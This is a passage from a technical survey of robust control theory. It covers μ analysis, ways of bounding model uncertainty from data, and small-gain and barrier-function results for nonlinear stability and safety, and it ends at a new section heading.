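Each step is tractable, but the combined problem isn't convex, and the iteration can stop at a controller that is not the best one. Packard and Doyle illustrate the difficulty with a small problem in which D contains two free positive numbers, z1 and z2. A satisfactory controller exists only if

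z1 + z2 > 2 and 1/z1 + 1/z2 > 200

The pairs (0.004, 3) and (3, 0.004) both work, but their midpoint does not. The values that work form two thin, separate strips, so a search that moves D in small steps could not get from one strip to the other without passing through values that fail. The final controller is still safe to use if its upper bound is below 1, because the guarantee does not depend on how the engineer found the controller.

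### Real parameters

The errors so far have been complex numbers. Allowing complex errors is safe but conservative when the unknown is a real number, such as the car's mass. For example, if M is the single number 1 + i, a complex error δ of size 0.71 makes 1 − Mδ zero, but no real error does.

Restricting the errors to real numbers makes μ discontinuous. If M is 1, δ = 1 makes 1 − Mδ zero, and μ is 1. If M is 1 + 0.001i, no real δ makes 1 − Mδ zero, and μ is 0. In a feedback loop, this can happen when the frequency response of M just touches the real axis. A tiny change in the model moves the curve off the axis, and the calculated margin jumps to a larger value. Packard and Doyle consider this a serious objection to using μ with real errors only, since every model is an approximation and computers work with finite precision.

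They also point out that, under mild assumptions, μ becomes continuous again once the analysis includes some complex uncertainty. Suppose the error is δ plus 0.01 times a complex error δc, with both δ and δc limited to the same size. The smallest dangerous size is then about 0.99 for both M = 1 and M = 1 + 0.001i. Most engineering problems already include a complex block, because of unmodeled dynamics or a performance requirement.

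### The cost of an exact answer

Ball and colleagues, as well as Lall (2001), in *Summary and conclusions*, state that computing μ exactly is NP-hard. A method whose running time grew only polynomially with the size of the problem could therefore also be used to solve thousands of difficult problems in scheduling, routing and logic. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For real parameters, the problem is difficult because twenty parameters have about a million combinations of extreme values, a hundred have about 10³⁰, and the worst case need not be at an extreme.

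This has limited practical importance because the bounds are usually good enough. According to Packard and Doyle, exceptions are more common with real parameters than with complex ones. Engineers can then split a parameter's range into smaller pieces and compute bounds for each, which takes longer but narrows the gap between the bounds.

Random sampling is the main alternative. NASA also drew random values for the vibration's frequency and damping, and some of them made the loop with the notch unstable. Sampling works well when failures are common, but it may miss a small dangerous region. Khatri (1999), in *Extensions to the structured singular value*, a thesis supervised by Doyle, writes that worst-case answers are too pessimistic for many real problems, while sampling takes a lot of computation when failures are rare. Khatri proposes combining the two by bounding the probability of failure,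 but the computation needed for these bounds grows exponentially on average.

### Errors that change over time

The condition that μ stays below 1 covers errors that are constant or that come from a system whose behaviour does not change over time. It doesn't cover an error that varies. Packard and Doyle give an example that, for one choice of its constants, comes to

x₁(n+1) = x₂(n)/g and x₂(n+1) = 0.5 g x₁(n)

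where g is an uncertain number between 1/3 and 3. If g is constant, both x₁ and x₂ halve every two steps, whatever its value, so the system is stable and passes the μ test. If g alternates between 3 and 1/3, x₁ grows by a factor of 4.5 every two steps.

Lall states that the scaled upper bound with a single D for all frequencies gives a necessary and sufficient test for errors that can vary arbitrarily. The bound that engineers use as an approximation for constant errors is thus exact for this larger class, which Ball and colleagues say can also represent nonlinear effects that the designer chose not to model. In the example, no D brings the bound below 1. For errors that vary slowly, the constant-error test is too optimistic and the arbitrary-variation test may be too strict. A car's mass, for example, changes as it burns fuel, but it can't jump back and forth within a second.

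### Trefethen's objection

Trefethen (2007), in *Why structured eigenvalue perturbation analysis may be inappropriate for analyzing robustness*, disputes the idea that engineers should use whatever they know about the structure of the errors. He argues that the distance from a nonsingular matrix A to the nearest singular matrix matters because its reciprocal, the norm of A⁻¹, measures how strongly the solution of Ax = b reacts to errors in the data. The risk of A actually becoming singular cannot be the reason, since a random perturbation makes A singular with probability zero. The sensitivity of the solution does not depend on the structure of possible perturbations.

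Trefethen suspects that the same holds for stability. A perturbation can make a stable system unstable with positive probability, but Trefethen thinks this may be a distraction, and that in practice we mainly want to know how strongly the system responds to disturbances. In Trefethen's example, the flow of a fluid between two plates has an unstable eigenvalue at a Reynolds number (a measure of the flow's speed relative to its viscosity) of 5772, but this eigenvalue has nothing to do with the instabilities that appear in such flows, according to Trefethen. Trefethen adds that complex perturbations are informative even when all the quantities in a system are real. Trefethen presents this view as a best guess and says that more complicated problems may require structured analysis.

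NASA's first example partly supports Trefethen. The unstructured margin of 0.196 is the reciprocal of 5.1, the loop's largest gain from disturbances at the plant's inputs to commands. An engineer would want to know this gain even if no signal could leak between the channels, and the structured stability margin doesn't reveal it. The jump from 1 to 0 for real errors also supports Trefethen's remark about complex perturbations, because complex μ shows that a system with M = 1 + 0.001i is nearly as fragile as one with M = 1.

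However, μ can also measure sensitivity. With a performance block, the analysis bounds the response to disturbances for every error in the set. The engineer can leave that block unstructured while giving the model errors their true structure. Another drawback of the unstructured measure is that it depends on the choice of units. For the first matrix in this section, changing units reduces it from 10 to 0.1, while μ stays at 0.1.

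Sometimes a model's structure guarantees stability. *Structured stability radii of dissipative Hamiltonian systems* (Prajapati, 2026) studies models of this kind, which are built from a system's energy. An analysis that allowed arbitrary perturbations of their equations would include cases that break this structure, for instance by creating energy from nothing. There is also some evidence that structure helps in fluid flow, the field of Trefethen's example. *Structured input-output analysis of oblique turbulent bands in Waleffe flow* (George and Liu, 2026) represents the nonlinear part of the flow equations as a structured Δ and uses structured singular values to measure how the flow responds. The analysis identified the wavelength and angle of the slanted turbulent bands that appear in full simulations.

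Trefethen's objection is therefore strongest against a structured stability margin reported alone, and weaker against an analysis that includes performance. In NASA's example, it would be sensible to report both the structured margin and the factor of 5.1. The wiring and mechanics of the real system determine whether a fifth of one command could ever leak into the other channel.

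## Where does the size of the bound come from?

Every test described so far requires the engineer to supply a bound on Δ. A μ calculation with a weight of 20% proves nothing about a plant whose error is 30%, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, wrote that no theory existed for choosing such bounds systematically, and that the problem was poorly posed. An engineer observes only inputs and outputs, so can attribute any gap between model and measurement to noise or to Δ. Several methods now produce a bound, and they differ mainly in their assumptions about behaviour not yet measured.

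### Physical knowledge and measured responses

Sometimes the engineer knows which effect the model neglects and needs only a limit on one quantity. If the maker of a throttle motor guarantees a time constant of at most 0.1 seconds, the engineer can calculate the weight for the neglected lag from that limit. The resulting bound is worst-case and holds at every frequency, including untested ones. It depends on the motor still meeting its specification years later and on the engineer having thought of every effect that matters.

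The other traditional method is measurement. The engineer drives the plant with sinusoids, one frequency at a time, and records how far its response differs from the model's. The weight is the largest difference over repeated tests, multiplied by a safety factor of perhaps 1.5 or 2. *Uncertainty Modelling and Robust Observer Synthesis using the Koopman Operator* (2024) applies the same idea to a population of similar systems and derives the weight from the residuals between a nominal plant and the others.

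The safety factor has to cover whatever happens between the test frequencies. Suppose the model omits a lightly damped vibration at 10 radians per second, which causes a relative error of

E(iω) = 0.05 × 100 / (100 − ω² + 0.2iω)

Tests at 9.5 and 10.5 radians per second would both measure an error of about 50%. At 10 radians per second the error is 250%, so a weight with a safety factor of 2 would be too small by a factor of 2.5. A finer grid would find the peak, but the engineer needs some idea of the damping to know how fine to make it. Amplitude matters too, since gentle tests would not have revealed the Gripen's rate limit. The resulting guarantee is worst-case in form, but it assumes the plant stays within the safety factor at untested frequencies and amplitudes.

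### Set-membership identification

Set-membership identification assumes a limit on the disturbance and keeps every model that could have produced the data without exceeding that limit. For example, the error in a loop might obey e(n+1) = a e(n) + w(n), where a is unknown and w is the disturbance. An engineer records successive errors of 1, 0.55 and 0.2. If |w| never exceeds 0.1, a must lie between 0.45 and 0.65 to fit the first step and between 0.18 and 0.545 to fit the second. Only values from 0.45 to 0.545 fit both.

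The answer depends heavily on the assumed limit:

| Assumed limit on \|w\| | Values of a that fit both steps |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.40 to 0.64 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 to 0.545 |
| 0.07 | 0.48 to 0.49 |
| 0.05 | none |

Suppose the true value is 0.52, with disturbances of 0.03 and −0.086. An engineer who assumes a limit of 0.05 immediately sees that something is wrong. One who assumes 0.07 gets a very narrow interval that excludes the true value, and these data don't reveal the error. More data would probably expose it, but only once a large enough disturbance occurs at the right moment.

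If the disturbance bound is correct, the true model is certainly in the set, so the guarantee is worst-case. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets for Control Dynamics via Set Membership* (2023) justifies assuming bounded disturbances by citing wind gusts on aircraft and heat exchange in buildings. Wind is bounded, but the method needs the value of the bound. *On the Sample Complexity of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (2024) lists learning a tight bound from data as future work.

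Noisy sensors make the problem harder because errors in past measurements enter the equation multiplied by the unknown coefficients. *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026) splits the set of consistent models into up to 2^(ℓp²) pieces, where p is the number of outputs and ℓ the number of past samples in the model. With two outputs and three past samples, that is up to 4096 pieces. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data* (2026) instead enlarges the noise bound by a factor. This factor must be a certified upper limit on how much the true plant amplifies the noise, so the engineer has to know something about the plant before identifying it.

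Counting the model's own error as part of w makes w harder to bound, because that error grows with the state and the command. *Disturbance-adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (2025) does include it, and notes that no limit on the total can be calculated in advance when the state may leave its permitted region. It builds the limit from recorded prediction errors instead. In its simulations, the objective value stayed close to that achieved with an exact model.

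### Coarse-ID control

Statistical methods replace the hard limit on the disturbance with a probability distribution. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) proposed such a method, called Coarse-ID control, in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*. It applies to a plant x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t) whose n states are all measured, with p inputs and independent Gaussian noise w. The engineer wants to minimize a quadratic cost but doesn't know A or B.

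1. Run N short experiments, called rollouts, with random inputs, and fit estimates of A and B by least squares.
2. Calculate error limits ε_A and ε_B that hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%.
3. Design a controller that is stable for every plant within those limits and has as low a cost as possible.

The error limits shrink in proportion to ((n + p)/N)^½, so halving them takes four times as many rollouts. They also depend on how strongly the inputs excite the plant's least responsive mode. The third step is a small-gain argument. Let g be the gain from disturbances to the state under the optimal controller K, and let ζ = (ε_A + ε_B‖K‖)g. If ζ is at most 1/5, the cost is at most (1 + 5ζ) times the optimum.

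Their example has three server racks, and Recht calls it a very fake data centre in *Coarse-ID Control*. Without cooling, each rack's excess temperature grows by 1% per step, plus a small contribution from its neighbours. The cost function penalizes cooling heavily. A least-squares fit may put a rack's growth factor below 1, which would mean that the rack cools by itself, and the optimizer then applies little cooling. For a single rack, an estimate of 0.95 instead of the true 1.01 leads to a controller that removes 0.9% of the excess temperature per step, slightly less than the growth, so the rack overheats.

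After 60 rollouts of six steps each, the controller designed as if the estimate were exact stabilized the true system in only about 80 of 100 trials and failed without warning in the rest. The robust design problem has no solution when the error limits are too large, so the engineer knows to collect more data. When the first controller worked, it often did better on the control objective than the robust one, and Recht adds that such controllers seem to do quite well in industry.

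The theoretical error limits are far too loose for this example. They apply only with at least 119 rollouts, and with 119 the limit on the error in B is about 11, although B itself has norm 1. Reducing that limit to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million rollouts. Dean and colleagues therefore used the bootstrap in their experiments. It simulates new data from the fitted model many times, refits the model each time, and takes a high percentile of the resulting errors as the limit. These limits were about twice the true error, which is tight enough to be useful, but their 95% confidence level is only approximate.

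In *What do we know about learning and the Linear Quadratic Regulator?*, Matni contrasts the probabilistic guarantees of machine learning with the worst-case guarantees of robust control. Coarse-ID control combines the two, since the estimate is within its limits with high probability, and if it is, the controller is certain to stabilize the plant. Both guarantees assume that A and B stay the same after the experiments and that the plant has no states beyond the n in the model. The second assumption rules out the hidden lags that robust control was invented to handle. The third step would tolerate such lags if they were small enough, because Dean and colleagues use only the size of the error there, but the second step doesn't measure them.

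### What data can rule out

An engineer can check a proposed bound against measurements. Smith and Doyle's check takes a nominal model, a bound on Δ, a bound on the noise and a record of inputs and outputs. It tests whether any combination of Δ and noise within those bounds could reproduce the record exactly. If none could, the record invalidates the model. Their version uses frequency-domain data and leads to a calculation much like the one for μ, with the search restricted to signals that fit the measurements. *A time-domain approach to model validation* (Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1994) gives tractable algorithms that work directly on signals recorded over time.

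Two samples are enough to illustrate the check. The nominal model is y = u, and the true plant is y = u + Δu + w, where Δ is linear and time-invariant. With the plant initially at rest, the engineer applies inputs of 1 and 1 and measures outputs of 1.0 and 1.3. The output of Δ is d₀ times the current input plus d₁ times the previous one, with further coefficients d₂, d₃ and so on for older inputs. If the noise w is zero, the first sample gives d₀ = 0 and the second gives d₀ + d₁ = 0.3, so d₁ = 0.3. The gain of Δ is therefore at least 0.3, which invalidates any bound below 30%.

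With noise of up to ν in each sample, d₀ only has to lie between −ν and ν, and d₀ + d₁ has to be within ν of 0.3. The smallest gain that explains the record then falls quickly:

| Noise limit ν | Smallest gain of Δ that explains the record |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0 |

A model with a 20% bound on Δ fails if the sensor is perfect but passes if the sensor's error can reach 0.1. The same record is therefore evidence of either a dangerous feedback effect or a poor sensor, depending on the error the engineer assumes. The engineer can distinguish the two by using a larger input. With inputs of 10 and 10, a Δ with d₁ = 0.3 produces an excess of 3, while sensor noise stays at 0.3. Smith and Doyle say that engineers run many experiments for this purpose.

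Passing the check proves little, because the two samples depend only on d₀ and d₁, so d₂ could be 5 and the record would be the same. Any finite record from rest gives a lower limit on the gain of Δ but no upper limit, unless the engineer also assumes how fast the effect of old inputs dies away. Smith and Doyle call the term "model validation" misleading because experiments can only invalidate a model, and a future experiment may do so.

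Gaussian noise makes even invalidation uncertain, because it can in principle produce any record. Liu and Chen's *Probabilistic Model Validation Problems with H∞ Type Uncertainties* therefore keeps the hard bound on Δ and calculates limits on the probability that the data will invalidate the model.

Smith and Doyle suggest repeating the check continuously while the controller is running to detect faults. A slow rise in the smallest Δ that explains the data would suggest wear, and a sudden jump would suggest a broken part.

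### Data from a running loop

Measurements from a plant under feedback can hide very large errors. Suppose x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), and the controller always applies u = Kx. The data then depend only on A + BK, and for any matrix E of the right size

A + BK = (A − EK) + (B + E)K

so the plant with matrices A − EK and B + E produces exactly the same data.

For a scalar example, let A = 1, B = 1 and K = −0.5. The error halves at each step. With E = −2, the other plant has A = 0 and B = −1, and its error also halves at each step. An engineer who assumes the plant is the first one might change K to −1 to remove the error in a single step. In the second plant, where commands act in the opposite direction, the error would then never shrink, and with any stronger K it would grow. Data collected at K = −0.5 cannot distinguish the two plants, no matter how much is collected. The adaptive controller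 in the Rohrs example had a similar problem under a constant reference.

Random disturbances to the state don't help, since u remains exactly −0.5 times x. The engineer has to break that relationship, either by collecting data at a second value of K or by adding a test signal r to the command. With u = −0.5x + r, the next error is 0.5x + r in the first plant and 0.5x − r in the second. The error in the estimate of B is roughly proportional to the ratio of noise to test signal, so halving the signal requires four times as much data for the same accuracy.

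In practice, engineers may have little chance to add test signals. Recht (2026), in *Reticulating Splines*, points out that expensive robots always run with their low-level controllers switched on, to protect the robots and the people around them. Recht concludes that engineers can't really identify such a robot's parameters and have to put guesses in their simulators. The identity proves this only for a fixed linear K with no added signal, but many machines run that way most of the time. Coarse-ID control avoids the problem by using random inputs and resetting the plant after a few steps, before an unstable one has gone far. This is much easier in a simulation than with an aircraft.

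### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into an error limit without assuming a particular distribution for them. Patel, Rayan and Tewari (2026), in *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems*, apply it to cases where engineers evaluate many designs of the same kind of machine, such as airfoils of different shapes. A neural network predicts the matrices A and B from the design's parameters. For the experiments, Patel and colleagues sampled 1000 designs for each kind of system and set aside 200 of them for calibration.

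For each of these 200 designs, they compare the predicted matrices with estimates from recorded trajectories and note the size of the error. For 95% coverage, the limit is the 191st smallest error. If a new design comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so it falls within the limit with probability at least 191/201, or just over 95%. The controller is then supposed to stabilize every plant within that distance of the prediction.

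The argument requires the new design to be exchangeable with the calibration designs, meaning that their order carries no information. This condition fails if an engineer picks an unusual shape because the network predicts it will perform well. The true matrices are unknown even for the calibration designs, so Patel and colleagues also assume Gaussian estimation errors and a condition on how the true matrices cluster around the prediction. The guarantee holds on average over designs, so it doesn't establish that the bound holds for a particular one.

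They tested the method on 1000 new designs for each of five simulated systems.

| System | Unstable cases | Median extra cost in stable cases |
|---|---|---|
| Load positioning | 7% | 0.1% |
| Airfoil | 27% | 0.1% |
| DC microgrid | 41% | about 0 |
| Nuclear plant | 56% | 24% |
| Furuta pendulum | 67% | 15% |

The competing methods were mostly worse, although one H-infinity design was unstable in only 6.5% of the microgrid cases. Such high failure rates are still surprising for a robust controller. Coverage means only that the true plant is probably in the set. Stability also requires a single controller that works for the whole set, which may not exist. The convergence proof assumes that the algorithm's controllers stabilize the whole set throughout the search, but there is no known efficient way to enforce this. Patel and colleagues consider the issue irrelevant in practice when the predictor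 is accurate enough, but the table suggests that the predictor wasn't accurate enough in several of these systems.

### Margins certified during operation

A controller that changes its margin also changes the data it receives next, which breaks exchangeability. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) develops a test that allows for this. The controller in the paper uses a barrier function, a number that is positive while a robot is in its safe region. At each step, the controller picks a command for which the model predicts a high enough value, with a margin c to spare. The robot stays safe if the actual value falls short of the prediction by no more than c.

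The robot starts with a large margin and tests smaller candidates as it moves. An e-value measures the evidence against a hypothesis. It is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the shortfall exceeds the candidate margin with a probability of at least 10% at every step. The evidence starts at 1. In their example, each step without an exceedance multiplies it by 1.05, and each exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. If the probability is exactly 10%, the average factor is

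0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

so the evidence has no tendency to grow. A theorem by Jean Ville then limits the probability that it ever reaches 20 to 5%, however often the robot checks. Reaching 20 takes 62 steps without an exceedance, and a single exceedance cancels the progress of about 12 of them. The data need not be independent, and their distribution may change.

A certificate of this kind shows only that the risk was below 10% at some point during the test. To use the margin now, Trakas and colleagues need a known limit on how fast the risk can rise as the robot's state, its commands and the disturbances change. They also need a fallback margin that is known to be safe everywhere. The resulting guarantee is that, with a chosen confidence, the probability of an exceedance stays below a chosen limit at every step.

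In 200 simulated runs of a robot in a maze, with a risk limit of 30% per step, the best version used an average margin 48% below the fallback and shortened the mission from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. No run broke the risk limit. Two existing methods, which control only the average frequency of exceedances over time, broke it at least once in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs. But with the crudest limit on how fast the risk can rise, the average margin was only 3% below the fallback, so most of the benefit came from detailed knowledge of the disturbances and the maze's geometry.

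A 30% risk per step is also a weak guarantee for a whole mission. Trakas and colleagues derive a bound on the probability that the robot ever leaves the safe region. At the 80% confidence used in that test, the bound reaches 100% five steps after the earliest possible certificate. The real risk is much lower because an exceedance rarely takes the robot out of the safe region, but the theorem doesn't quantify the difference.

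The fallback margin has to come from outside the test. In the maze, the controller was given the maximum size of the disturbance and a limit on how fast its distribution could change. Assuming a smaller possible rise in risk improved performance, but the guarantee no longer holds if the assumed rise is too small. The method can therefore safely tighten a bound the engineer already trusts, but it can't supply the first one.

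## How far do the bounds reach beyond linear systems and beyond stability?

A gain is a single number, so it bounds the amplification of small and large signals by the same factor. In many nonlinear systems, the amplification depends on the signal's size. For these systems, engineers replace the number with a function of that size, and the small-gain theorem still works, though often only within a limited region. The theorem also has a version for safety, the requirement that a system never enter a forbidden set of states. When the model is learned from data, the proofs are much the same, but the bound on the model's error is harder to justify.

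### Gain functions

The system dx/dt = −x³ + u has no finite gain, because the ratio of x's settled value to a constant input grows without limit as the input shrinks. An input of 0.001 makes x settle at 0.1, a hundred times the input, while an input of 1000 makes it settle at 10, a hundredth of the input. But x never ends up larger than the cube root of the input's peak. Control theorists call the function that gives this bound, γ(r) = r^(1/3), a gain function.

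In 1989 Eduardo Sontag built a definition of stability on this idea. A system with state x and input u is input-to-state stable if

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖u‖)

for every starting state and every bounded input. Here ‖u‖ is the input's peak value, not its energy. The term β depends on the starting state and fades to zero over time. The gain function γ is zero at zero and rises continuously with the size of the input. For a stable linear system, γ(r) is just a constant times r.

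Zhong-Ping Jiang, Andrew Teel and Laurent Praly proved a small-gain theorem for such systems in 1994. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2009), in *Small Gain Theorems for Large Scale Systems*, review it and extend it to networks. Let γ12 be the gain function from the second system to the first, and γ21 the one from the first to the second. In its simplest form, the condition is

γ12(γ21(s)) < s for every s > 0

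A signal of any size must therefore be smaller after one pass around the loop. If both gain functions are constants times s, the product of the constants must be below one, as in the linear theorem.

The simple form is enough when each system's bound is the largest of the separate effects on it. If the effects add up, as in the definition above, each trip around the loop must shrink the signal by an amount that grows without limit as the signal grows. Suppose a trip turns an error s into s²/(1 + s), which is always less than s, and an outside push then adds 1. The loop always removes less than 1 per trip, so the error rises by 1/(1 + s) each time and grows without limit.

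The proof can also produce a certificate in the form of a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V that falls whenever the state is large compared with the input. The engineer first finds one for each system, V1 and V2. If the simple condition holds, some function σ lies between γ21 and the inverse of γ12, and the larger of V1 and σ⁻¹(V2) is a Lyapunov function for the whole loop. Dashkovskiy and colleagues prove that a similar construction exists for any number of systems. They work it out explicitly for three, but doubt that anyone would want to do so for many more.

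### A certificate that covers only a region

Suppose the controller in the earlier toy loop still halves the error each second, but the omitted effect is now proportional to the square of the error:

e(n+1) = 0.5 e(n) + 0.1 e(n)²

The known part has a gain of 2, so the composed gain function is 0.2s², which is less than s only when s is below 5. An error of 4 shrinks to 3.6 and then towards zero, but an error of 6 grows to 6.6 and keeps growing without limit. The certificate covers only errors below 5.

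Outside pushes also have to stay small. Starting from zero error, the limit for a constant push is 0.625. A push of 0.6 takes the error to 2, where it stays. With a push of 0.7, the error never settles. It rises from 2.1 to 3.0 between the 8th and the 19th second, slowly enough to look as if it is settling, then passes 5 at 29 seconds and keeps growing without bound. Tests with small signals would not reveal this limit, because at an error of 0.1 the omitted effect is only 0.001.

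Gain functions can also prove that an error stays bounded when the linear small-gain test fails. If the omitted effect is 0.6 times the error but never exceeds 3, the loop gain for small errors is 1.2, so the linear test fails. For errors above 6, however, the composed gain function is smaller than the error itself, so a small error can grow to 6 but not beyond it. The engineer still can't prove that the error dies away.

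### Integral quadratic constraints

Gain bounds and passivity are both inequalities on an integral of squares and products of a block's input u and output y. A gain of at most 1 means ∫(u² − y²)dt ≥ 0, and passivity means ∫uy dt ≥ 0. Alexandre Megretski and Anders Rantzer turned this into a general method in 1997. The engineer writes down any inequalities of this kind that the unknown or nonlinear block is known to satisfy, possibly with different weights at different frequencies. If the known linear part forces the opposite strict inequality at every frequency, no persistent signal can satisfy both, and under some technical conditions the loop is stable. The engineer can also add several inequalities with nonnegative weights, and finding good weights is a convex problem.

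The cruise control's throttle shows the benefit. It passes commands unchanged up to its limits, so it satisfies ∫y(u − y)dt ≥ 0. Under the proportional rule with k = 5, the rest of the loop is G = 6.6/(s + 0.010), whose gain of 660 is far too large for the small-gain test. A test that uses the throttle's inequality requires only that the real part of G(iω) stay above −1. The real part is positive at every frequency for every positive k, so the throttle's limits alone cannot destabilize the nominal loop. Lags in the torque would change G, and the engineer would have to repeat the check.

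### Staying out of a forbidden set

A stable system can still be unsafe. A car may return to its lane after every disturbance but hit a barrier on the way back. A system can also be safe without ever settling, like a car that circles a track forever and stays on the road.

To prove safety, engineers use a barrier function h(x), which is positive or zero in the safe states and negative in the others. The controller has to ensure that

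dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive α. Then h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never becomes negative. Suppose a robot must not cross a line, and h is its distance x from the line. If the robot sets its own speed u, so that dx/dt = u, and α is 1 per second, it may approach at 1 m/s from a metre away but only at 0.1 m/s from 10 cm.

If something missing from the model pushes the robot towards the line at up to 0.2 m/s, a robot driving at the permitted limit, u = −x, can end up as much as 20 cm past it. The engineer can prevent this by adding a margin of 0.2 to the right-hand side of the condition. The robot then never crosses the line, but without a push it can't get closer than 20 cm. If the push is 0.3 m/s, the robot can still cross the line by 10 cm.

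A violation that grows gradually with the disturbance is often acceptable, and *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) introduced barrier functions for this case. A system is input-to-state safe if it never leaves an enlarged safe set,

h(x) + γ(‖d‖) ≥ 0

where ‖d‖ is the largest value of the disturbance and γ is a gain function. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives the reason for wanting this property: unmodeled effects and disturbances may prevent a system from carrying out its controller's commands exactly. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) prefers the name "disturbance-to-state safety", since the input in question is a disturbance, and traces controllers with the property back to 2006.

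The standard way to obtain such a controller adds a term to the command that pushes away from the boundary. Let a be the rate at which the command changes h. Adding a/ε to a command that was safe without disturbances gives

dh/dt ≥ −αh + a²/ε − a|d| ≥ −αh − εd²/4

The last step completes the square, so h never falls below −ε‖d‖²/(4α) if it starts above that level. For the robot at the line, a = 1, so ε = 5 adds 0.2 m/s to the command, and a push of 0.3 m/s can take the robot at most 11 cm past the line. The engineer doesn't need to know the size of the push in advance. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) bounds the effect of disturbances on a humanoid robot's commands the same way.

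All of these results treat d as a signal with a finite peak. If d includes a model error that grows with the command, that peak depends on the controller's commands. A smaller ε means larger commands and possibly a larger error. To bound the violation, an engineer then has to account for how the command and the error affect each other around the loop, as in the small-gain theorem.

### A small-gain theorem for safety

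Wang, Liu and Jiang (2026), in *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, do this for networks in which one safety violation can cause another. For example, a robot that backs away from an obstacle may force its neighbour towards a different one. The theorem assigns a function h_i to each safety requirement, with negative values for violations, and assumes that h_i never falls below the lowest of four terms:

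- the effect of the starting state, which fades over time
- γ_ij applied to the lowest value h_j has had so far, for each other requirement j
- the effect of outside disturbances
- a constant that is zero or negative

Each γ_ij is zero as long as h_j is not negative, so a requirement affects the others only when it is violated. A further assumption is that the temporary effects of the system's state are limited whenever the violations and disturbances are.

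The condition concerns every cycle of requirements in the network that visits none of them twice. For a cycle of three, it is

γ12(γ23(γ31(s))) > s for every s < 0

so a violation must come back smaller. If each robot passes on half of its violation to the next, 8 cm becomes 4 cm, then 2 cm, and returns to the first robot as 1 cm. Single links may amplify, as long as the cycle as a whole does not. The theorem then bounds the worst violation anywhere in the network in terms of the starting state, the disturbances and the constants.

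According to Wang and colleagues, two earlier theorems of this kind required the composed function to shrink positive values as well. That restricts how the robots influence each other even when all of them are safe and the influence does no harm. A third earlier theorem dropped this requirement but needed smoother gain functions and a condition on the derivative of every h_i. The new theorem needs only the bounds over time listed above, and it allows a violation to grow before it recedes.

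They use it to justify a simple controller for groups of robots that other researchers had tested in experiments but, as far as Wang and colleagues know, never proved safe. Each robot follows its commanded velocity, and virtual springs push it away from any obstacle or robot that comes too close. Their simulation has three robots and ten obstacles. Each robot has to stay at least 0.5 from the obstacles and 0.1 from the other robots, with commanded speeds of up to 0.3 and disturbances of 0.12. Here the theorem requires a spring stiffness above about 8.7. The robots kept their distances with a stiffness of 9 but came too close to obstacles with a stiffness of 0.3. Since 0.3 is about a thirtieth of the required stiffness, the failed run doesn't show how close the condition is to the true limit.

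The robots in this example have no inertia and reach any commanded velocity instantly. If the velocity followed the command through two simple lags of T seconds each, a spring of stiffness 9 would make a single robot next to an obstacle oscillate with ever-growing amplitude once T exceeded 0.22 seconds. The safety theorem calls for a stiffer spring, but the unmodeled lags limit how stiff it can be. Proving safety with the lags included would require new estimates for every h_i.

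Wang and colleagues also apply the theorem to an unmodeled effect that depends on the system's state. In the basic version, the effect must not push towards danger while the system is inside the safe set. It may do so once the system has left, but any further violation this causes must be smaller than the existing one. Many model errors would fail this test, and for those the engineer has to accept a permanent allowance, such as the constant in the list above.

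### Controllers that learn while the model is wrong

The adaptive controllers of the 1980s could drift into instability because of dynamics their designers had left out. Chen, Ghai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification*, ask how large such an omission a learning controller can tolerate with a proof of stability. Their plant is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t) + f(t)

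with d states and d commands. The controller doesn't know A or B, only that neither has a norm above M and that every direction of the state responds to some command by at least a factor L. The signal f is an outside disturbance. The unmodeled part w can depend on the entire history of the state in any way, as long as its norm up to any time is at most h times the norm of the state.

The small-gain theorem gives a weak bound here because a controller that must work for every such plant needs a gain that grows exponentially with d. The theorem can therefore guarantee stability only for errors h up to roughly 1/M^d. Chen and colleagues construct a controller that tolerates h up to 1/(12√d) for any M. For M = 2 and d = 10, this raises the tolerable error from about 0.1% to 2.6%.

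The controller works in stages:

1. It guesses an upper limit on the size of the disturbance.
2. It sends a very large command in each direction in turn. The response drowns out everything else and reveals B one column at a time.
3. It uses the estimate of B to push the state far along each axis, then sends no command for one step and observes the result. This reveals the columns of A, each with an error of about 3h.
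4. It chooses commands that nearly cancel A, so that the state would at least halve at each step without disturbances or model error.
5. If the state ever grows more than the guess allows, it raises the guess and starts again.

The small-gain theorem uses a single gain to describe the whole process, and most of that gain comes from the experiments in the second and third stages. After those experiments, the loop has a small gain and can tolerate a much larger error, so the proof treats the stages separately.

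Stability in this sense may be of little practical use. For M = 2, L = 1 and only two states, the proof allows the norm of the state to reach about 10²³ times the assumed disturbance. Some exponential growth with d is unavoidable for any controller, but much of this figure comes from large constants in the proof. The bound on w must also hold at states this large, where few nonlinear plants resemble a linear model.

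The result requires as many independent commands as states, which most machines lack. Chen and colleagues leave the general case open, but show how control can fail there, using a plant with two states and one command. The first state doubles at each step, and the command can influence it only through a link of strength ε from the second state. A model error of size ε can remove this link, and then no controller can stop the first state from growing, so any method can tolerate only errors smaller than ε.

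### Reachability with a learned model

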